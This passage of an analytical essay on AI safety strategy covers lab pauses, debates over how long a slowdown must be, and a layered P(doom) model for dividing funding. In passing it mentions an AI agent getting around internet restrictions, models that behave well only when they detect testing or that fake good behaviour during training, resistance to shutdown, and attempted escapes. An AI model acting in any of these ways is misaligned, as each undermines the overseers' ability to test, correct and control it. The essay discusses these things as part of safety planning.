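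OpenAI's September pause went much further. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered all other training, evaluation and use of tools for OpenAI's most capable models. An AI agent needs tools to run experiments, so a pause this broad also keeps the strongest models from doing alignment research, and it stops people from running many of the tests that would show whether the models are safe. The pause was reasonable as an emergency measure, since OpenAI had just found an agent getting around its internet restrictions, but it would be a poor design for a year-long slowdown.

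These pauses suggest that a few weeks can be enough to fix a security fault. They provide almost no evidence about whether a year would be enough to learn how to shape an AI's goals, because neither company paused long enough to try.

### A year or two, or many years

In his September essay, Amodei says two things changed his mind about speed. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used that time for alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

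The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses Amodei has in mind as better operations, alignment, interpretability and more time for testing. In the November essay he again rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

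The AI Futures Project answered the next day. Lifland welcomes much of the essay but doesn't believe people are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He expects the work to need many years of slowdown, so he wants a deal with China.

Part of this disagreement may be about how much safety is enough. If two years of research cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10, Amodei could fairly call that a large reduction while Lifland still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in the second essay Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he mentions international coordination only sparingly.

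Mowshowitz and Amodei seem to disagree about what work remains. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the operational excellence theory of alignment, meaning that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. A year or two is a sensible estimate if what remains is careful engineering. But if the work includes a discovery that no one has made, nobody can predict how long it will take, and a fixed-length slowdown may end too soon.

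Amodei's proposals also look small beside his own target. In the AI Futures Project's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the automation of AI research by two weeks and that of white-collar work by four. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and it is only one of his five principles, but it would have to be much longer to produce a year's delay.

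The two sides also disagree about what kind of limit to use. Amodei has more confidence in checkpoints, which bar a company from training or releasing a model with a dangerous capability until its safety measures catch up. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. 80,000 Hours sees the appeal of checkpoints because they delay development only for as long as the safety problem lasts. But checkpoints depend on tests, which Astra's testers have shown can be unreliable. They also tend to take effect when a model is already close to dangerous.

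Checkpoints give AI companies a strong reason to pay for alignment research, because a company stopped at one can resume development by solving the safety problem. A limit on computing gives companies time but no particular reason to use it for that research. Governments could combine the two by limiting everyone's computing, exempting safety work, and raising the limit for companies whose methods pass outside tests.

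Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping too little would be a far worse mistake than stopping too much, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget about AI for long. If she is right, people should prepare for a pause of many years even if they hope for two. A government can end a ten-year agreement early if the research goes well, but a two-year pause that turns out to be too short will be hard to extend, because some participants will already have planned to resume.

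### Money for alignment or money for a slowdown

If a slowdown and alignment research each make the other more useful, it isn't obvious which should get the next donation. Herd and cousin_it (2026), two members of the forum LessWrong, debated this in private, revising their statements in response to each other until both were willing to publish. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, they report that they persuaded each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot".

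Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) gives the fullest summary of those points, but it is satire written by an AI model, so the details call for some caution. In its account, cousin_it argued that activism to slow AI is undervalued and that some money should shift to it, because AI companies move faster than the society around them. cousin_it added that campaigners don't have to be engineers, since Ralph Nader made cars safer without ever working on car technology. Herd answered that broad arguments can't settle the matter because it depends on the particular project. He offered simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers' own estimates.

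The exchange also covered the worry behind the Crucial Scenario, that some safety work does harm by preventing warning shots. One participant compared refusing to do that work until the last minute, so that the warnings can happen, to playing chicken with the headlights out. The participants were more moderate on resignations than either side of the SURA dispute. They thought that ideally fewer than 5 per cent of alignment staff at AI companies would quit loudly, along with a larger share of capability staff. If all the worried people left, they reasoned, only optimists would remain to decide what was safe.

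They ended by recommending work on both alignment and slowing AI, along with better models for choosing between them. Each depends on the other, since more money for alignment achieves little if researchers have no time, and more time achieves little if no one is doing alignment research. When there are many researchers, even a short delay can add a lot of research time. A person who does alignment research for ten years contributes ten researcher-years, while delaying AI by a week would give 1,000 alignment researchers about 19 more researcher-years in total. But most campaigners can't count on delaying AI by even a day, and a week adds that much only if the researchers can work normally during it.

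### What to measure

According to Barlark, Herd's first priority is to find out whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman ones. That is also the most useful thing to know when judging a slowdown, and companies could start measuring it with models they already have.

One team of researchers could try to fix a fault, such as deceiving the user, using only models at least a year old, while a second team with the same budget used the newest model. Both would then test their methods on a still newer model that neither had seen. If the first team did nearly as well, alignment research could make good progress during a long freeze. If its methods failed, researchers would need a steady supply of new models, and a slowdown in small steps would be better than a freeze. Repeating the experiment with models two and three years old would show how quickly the research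 becomes outdated.

Settling the dispute between Amodei and Lifland also requires knowing how fast alignment methods are improving on models their inventors haven't seen. Suppose a method misses a serious fault in 10 per cent of difficult cases, and people would accept 0.01 per cent. If researchers cut the rate tenfold every six months, they will get there in a year and a half, about as Amodei hopes. If they only halve it every six months, they will need about five years, and a deal with China to slow development for that long.

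Both measurements depend on tests that a model can't detect. If Astra behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a slowdown may end too early. Better tests should therefore be among the first things researchers work on during a slowdown. Even with perfect tests, no one can try a method on a superintelligence before one exists. A fault rate that kept falling through five generations of models would be good evidence about the sixth, but much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than that. People who think such a system could arrive in a single leap have reason to want the slower schedule, regardless of the trend.

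## How to divide effort when no one knows which story is true

Funders have to decide what to support before researchers know how fast alignment is improving or whether a ban could last, and they may be wrong about which survival story is true. The survival-stories article includes a simple model that can turn uncertain beliefs into priorities, although it leaves out several important factors.

### From beliefs to P(doom)

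Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to a series of up to four coin tosses, with coins that may be weighted. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and nobody tosses the rest. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Four tails in a row mean destruction, so

P(doom) = chance that a technical plateau fails × chance that a ban fails × chance that alignment fails × chance that oversight fails.

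Each chance after the first assumes that all the earlier layers have failed.

They try the formula on several invented characters. Two are useful for thinking about priorities: an "alignment fan", who trusts alignment most, and a "cultural plateau fan", who trusts a ban most. The table gives the chance of success each assigns to each story.

| | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|
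| Technical plateau | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau (ban) | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 21.6% | 47.88% |

The alignment fan's chances of failure are 90, 80, 50 and 60 per cent, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

The formula multiplies the chances that each story fails, so disagreements about the stories compound. Someone who gives every story a 90 per cent chance of saving humanity gets a P(doom) of one in ten thousand, while someone who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent, 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the first person is far too confident. Even if the two plateaus together had an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight would need a combined 75 per cent chance to bring P(doom) down to 5 per cent.

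However, people can disagree hugely about P(doom) and still agree about priorities. If the alignment fan became 90 per cent confident of a technical plateau, her P(doom) would fall to 2.4 per cent, and any improvement in the other three layers would be worth a ninth of what it was before. But the value of alignment work relative to work on a ban or on oversight would not change. She would have a reason to move money towards reducing the harms of limited AI, but not to change how she divides whatever she still spends on extremely powerful AI.

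### What ten points are worth

The article stops at these totals. The calculations below extend its formula and invented inputs, so the exact figures mean little, but comparing them is informative.

This table shows how far P(doom) would fall, in percentage points, if a project raised one layer's chance of success by ten percentage points. The last column is for someone who thinks the two characters are equally likely to be right.

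| Ten points added to | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment | 4.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Oversight | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Both characters gain most by improving the layer they already trust most. For the alignment fan, a ten-point improvement in alignment cuts its chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent, which lowers P(doom) by a fifth. A ten-point improvement in a ban cuts its chance of failure from 80 to 70 per cent, which lowers P(doom) by only an eighth.

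This argument for working on the layer most likely to succeed depends on measuring progress in percentage points. If a project instead prevented a tenth of a layer's remaining failures, P(doom) would fall by a tenth whichever layer it was. Working on the most promising layer is the better choice only if ten points are as easy to gain there as anywhere else.

The undecided person should put alignment first. The cultural plateau fan would put a ban first, but alignment is a close second on his figures, while a ban is a poor third on the other fan's. A ban should come first only for someone more than about 65 per cent confident that the cultural plateau fan is right.

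### When helping one layer harms another

Some safety work strengthens one layer but weakens another, as the safeguard does in the Crucial Scenario. Suppose a measure raises oversight's chance of success by ten percentage points and lowers a ban's by ten. The alignment fan's P(doom) falls from 21.6 to 20.25 per cent, so she should support the measure. The cultural plateau fan's P(doom) rises from 47.88 to 48.64 per cent, so he should oppose it.

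They can also work out how large a drop in a ban's chance of success they would accept in return for those ten points. The largest drop worth accepting is the ban's chance of failure, times the gain in oversight, divided by oversight's new chance of failure. For the alignment fan that is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 16 points, most of the 20 per cent chance she gives a ban. For the cultural plateau fan it is 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 8.75 points.

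These two people could agree on every fact about the measure and still vote differently, but the stakes are small. The measure lowers P(doom) by 1.35 points on the alignment fan's view and raises it by 0.76 on the cultural plateau fan's. Either would gain several times as much from a project that improved one layer and harmed none. For someone who thinks the two views are equally likely, the measure lowers P(doom) by about 0.3 points, and a small error in any of the inputs could turn that into an increase.

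Finding out which character is right before choosing would help modestly with ordinary projects. The undecided person expects to gain 5.2 points by backing alignment. If she could learn the truth first, she would back either alignment or a ban, depending on who was right, and gain 5.6 points on average, so the knowledge is worth at most about 8 per cent of her budget. The knowledge is worth much more for the measure that harms a ban. She would adopt that measure only if the alignment fan was right, and her average gain would rise from 0.3 points to about 0.7. Research into which story is most likely is therefore most useful for judging measures that some people expect to do harm.

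Pursuing a ban can also weaken the other layers. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) imagines that a warning shot turns governments against AI and research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly by improving itself. By then the methods for controlling it are out of date, so the failed ban has weakened oversight. He suggests something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents slowed the development of safer reactors.

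By the same arithmetic, if a campaign adds ten points to the chance of a ban, the alignment fan should reject it if its failure would lower the chance of alignment by more than about seven points. The cultural plateau fan could accept a drop of about 13. The damage in Grossi's example comes from cutting off safety research along with everything else, so campaigners could avoid much of it by exempting that research from the ban. He also imagines an AI that reads history, learns that people tried to prevent its existence and concludes that they are a threat. That is much more speculative, and it's hard to see what a campaigner should do about it.

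### What a point costs

The formula doesn't include the cost of adding a point to a layer. For the alignment fan, a point on alignment is worth 1.6 times as much as a point on a ban. But if a million dollars would buy either one point on alignment or two on a ban, she should fund the ban, even though she thinks it is much less likely to succeed. The first few people working on something often find the easiest improvements, so money spent on a neglected story can do more good than money spent on a popular one.

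A technical plateau is the extreme case, because no one can make it more likely. If its probability were ten percentage points higher, the alignment fan's P(doom) would fall by 2.4 points.

Whether to spread money across several layers also depends on costs. If every point cost the same, concentrating on one layer would work better under the formula. Twenty points on alignment would lower the alignment fan's P(doom) to about 13 per cent, while ten on alignment and ten on oversight would lower it only to 14.4 per cent. But each further point on the same layer usually costs more. If the money budgeted for the second ten points on alignment would buy fewer than about seven, she should spend it on oversight instead.

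No one has reliable figures for any of this. A funder can still ask each applicant what the project would change and what would happen without it. Those questions are easier to answer than whether alignment has a 40 or a 50 per cent chance of succeeding.

### Layers that fail together

Putting average chances into the formula makes P(doom) too low when the layers share a cause of failure. Suppose there is an even chance that companies and countries will race to build powerful AI. If they race, the chances of a ban, alignment and oversight succeeding are 5, 30 and 20 per cent. If they don't, the chances are 35, 70 and 60 per cent. The averages are 20, 50 and 40 per cent, the same as the alignment fan's figures. With her 10 per cent chance of a technical plateau, P(doom) is about 48 per cent with a race and 7 per cent without one. That averages to about 27 per cent, whereas putting the average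 chances into the formula gives 21.6 per cent.

The formula is correct, but people are likely to forget its conditions when they estimate the layers one at a time. If a ban and alignment have both failed, there is probably a race, and oversight is less likely to work than it is on average.

Safety work can also target a cause that affects several stories at once. In this example, reducing the chance of a race from 50 to 40 per cent would lower P(doom) by about four percentage points, nearly as much as raising alignment's chance of success by ten points.

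Grossi finds another link, between alignment and oversight. Some oversight methods use AI to supervise AI, and he assumes these fail if alignment fails. If every layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, P(doom) is 6.25 per cent. If half of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of working once alignment has failed, and P(doom) rises to 9.375 per cent. When he also removes oversight methods that amount to a ban, P(doom) reaches about 10.4 per cent.

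This increase of a half or more comes partly from treating each kind of oversight as equally likely, which he does because he has no information about which is likelier. He acknowledges that the principle behind this is controversial. The claim that no AI can help once alignment has failed also seems too strong, since an older, weaker model may still be trustworthy when the newest one is not. Still, his argument is a good reason to fund some oversight that doesn't depend on AI, such as physical shutdown systems and human investigators.

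The same problem arises within alignment research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail one time in ten, as often as a single technique would.

Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three fit easily into how companies train models now: feedback from humans, feedback from another AI that follows written principles, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Any of them could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging work turned out to be no easier than doing it.

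Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. Representation engineering means finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, each technique covers weaknesses of the other. The main weakness that remains is that a model may behave well in training and then generalise dangerously, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could combine it with the usual training.

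These comparisons come from reasoning about the techniques, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. Counting weaknesses also gives common and rare ones equal weight. But Dung and Mai are right that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from their existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose a company's present method misses 20 per cent of dangerous cases. Adding a method that misses only 10 per cent, all of them cases the old one also misses, would leave 10 per cent undetected. Adding a worse method that misses 30 per cent, independently of the first, would leave only 6 per cent.

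Dung and Mai also point out that the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to carry a high safety tax. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to fund it, so Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop it. If a government only adds to companies' existing alignment spending, it may get another safeguard with the same weaknesses as the existing ones.

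Some safety researchers would stop thinking of safety as layers altogether. Grossi says that accidents in complex systems often come from parts interacting in unexpected ways, so safety is a property of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from earlier disasters, recommends designing hazards out of a system rather than controlling them. For AI, this might mean never connecting a powerful agent to the controls of an electricity grid, instead of connecting it and adding another monitor. That would protect people whether the failure came from bad goals, poor monitoring or a human attacker.

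### Stories nobody has thought of

Dung argues that any survival story left off the list of four makes P(doom) too high, so the formula gives an upper limit. He also suggests estimating P(doom) by listing the ways AI could destroy humanity and adding up their chances, without counting any case twice. A missing disaster makes that total too low, so it gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

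Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will miss a party. If you have listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as possible reasons, it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason you hadn't thought of. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know from experience why people miss parties, and no one has experience of living with extremely powerful AI.

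The original article suggests a possible fifth layer for "other survival stories". Grossi objects that nobody can put a sensible number on it. If each of the four known stories has a 50 per cent chance, giving the extra layer 50 per cent too would halve P(doom) to about 3.1 per cent. If that layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, P(doom) would be 0.39 per cent.

If the choice of strategy doesn't affect an unknown survival story, that story reduces P(doom) by the same proportion under every strategy, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. But Grossi adds that nobody knows whether strategy affects unknown stories, since they might depend on the known ones in ways no one can foresee.

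That is a reason to keep some money uncommitted and to avoid irreversible steps. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping alignment methods in reserve. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers would benefit from having a different kind of training ready, such as Thornley's method for making agents indifferent to how long they run.

### Three ways to divide a budget

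The simplest rule is to back the most likely story. This is a reasonable starting point for one small donor who knows a field well, since her money won't change the cost of a point very much, but it works badly for a whole movement. If everybody backs alignment, the best alignment projects soon have all the money they can use while cheap work on the other stories goes undone. Funders who back different stories may also undo each other's work. A funder who backs alignment might pay for a measure that helps oversight and harms a ban, while one who backs cultural plateau pays to block it. Both would have been better off spending the money on something else.

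Spreading effort across the stories avoids the crowding and means that some expertise in the alternatives will exist if the favourite fails. But equal shares would be hard to defend, because spending can't bring about a technical plateau and the other layers don't cost the same to improve. Spreading money also doesn't resolve the conflicts between stories. A foundation could fund a safeguard with one grant and, with another, a campaign that the safeguard undermines, so it has to consider the combined effects of its grants.

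A third rule is to prefer actions that help under several stories. If a project raised the chances of success for a ban, alignment and oversight by only four percentage points each, it would cut the alignment fan's P(doom) by about 4.0 points and the cultural plateau fan's by about 6.9. Each would get close to the same reduction from adding ten points to their favourite layer, and they wouldn't have to agree about anything else to support the project.

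This rule can favor weak projects, because they often sound useful to everyone. A project that adds one point to each layer is worth only about a point to the alignment fan, however many stories it helps. Anyone using the rule should therefore consider the size of the benefit as well as its breadth, and check whether the project would damage any layer.

People with opposed forecasts have already tried something like it. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a decade. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article (Kapoor, 2025), their shared recommendations include openness by developers, independent audits, government capacity to track AI, and a rule against unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

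They did this without having to agree about the future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and someone who thinks the idea makes no sense can't sensibly compromise on a partial superintelligence, but they can both want an auditor.

### Evaluation, incident reporting and verification

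Outside evaluation does well by the third rule. Independent testers can check whether a company's monitoring works and find faults for alignment researchers to study. They can also give governments evidence for a slowdown. If AI never becomes extremely powerful, they would still catch medical software that misses sick patients.

Testing can do harm if a weak test reassures people. Suppose good testing adds four points to each of the three layers, but governments treat a passed test as proof of safety and the chance of a ban falls by four points instead. The alignment fan's P(doom) would still fall to about 19.5 per cent, but the cultural plateau fan's would fall only to about 46 per cent, so he would lose most of the benefit. Both should therefore want evaluators who can publish inconclusive results, and a rule that companies may not treat such results as a pass.

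Incident reporting is probably the safest of the three choices because it helps under every story and eases the conflict over accidents. The cultural plateau fan opposed the measure that raised oversight's chances by ten points and lowered a ban's by ten, but he would have broken even if the ban's chances had fallen by only 8.75. If lawmakers combined the measure with a reporting rule that restored two of the ban's lost points, his P(doom) would fall to about 47.4 per cent and he could support the package.

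The benefit depends on what companies have to report and who reads the reports. If a company can describe an attempted escape as a software fault, or if the reports stay in an agency's files, campaigners get no warning they can use. Publishing full details could help attackers, so a sensible law would give investigators everything and, once the company had fixed the weakness, give the public a summary.

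The value of verification varies more from story to story. It matters most for a ban or an international slowdown. Some of the same tools could help overseers find a system running where it shouldn't be, and alignment research would benefit if an agreement gave it more time. If the technical plateau story is true, though, the money spent on verification would be largely wasted, and governments could use the tools to control ordinary computing. P(doom) doesn't measure those losses, but they matter to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

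Governments can reduce that conflict by funding research on the tools now and waiting for stronger evidence before requiring them in every chip.

### If every story fails

P(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity, regardless of when, so it leaves out the extra years that a delay would give people even if every survival story failed. At the alignment fan's P(doom) of 21.6 per cent, delaying doom by ten years without making it less likely would give people about two extra years on average. At the cultural plateau fan's P(doom), it would give them nearly five.

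Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote that delay also carries a risk, because it would postpone any protection advanced AI might give humanity from other dangers, such as pandemics. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year and AI would halve it. Waiting ten years would then add about half a percentage point to the total risk. If alignment researchers used those years to raise their chance of success by even two points, the alignment fan's P(doom) would fall by nearly 0.9 points, which is more than the risk added by waiting.
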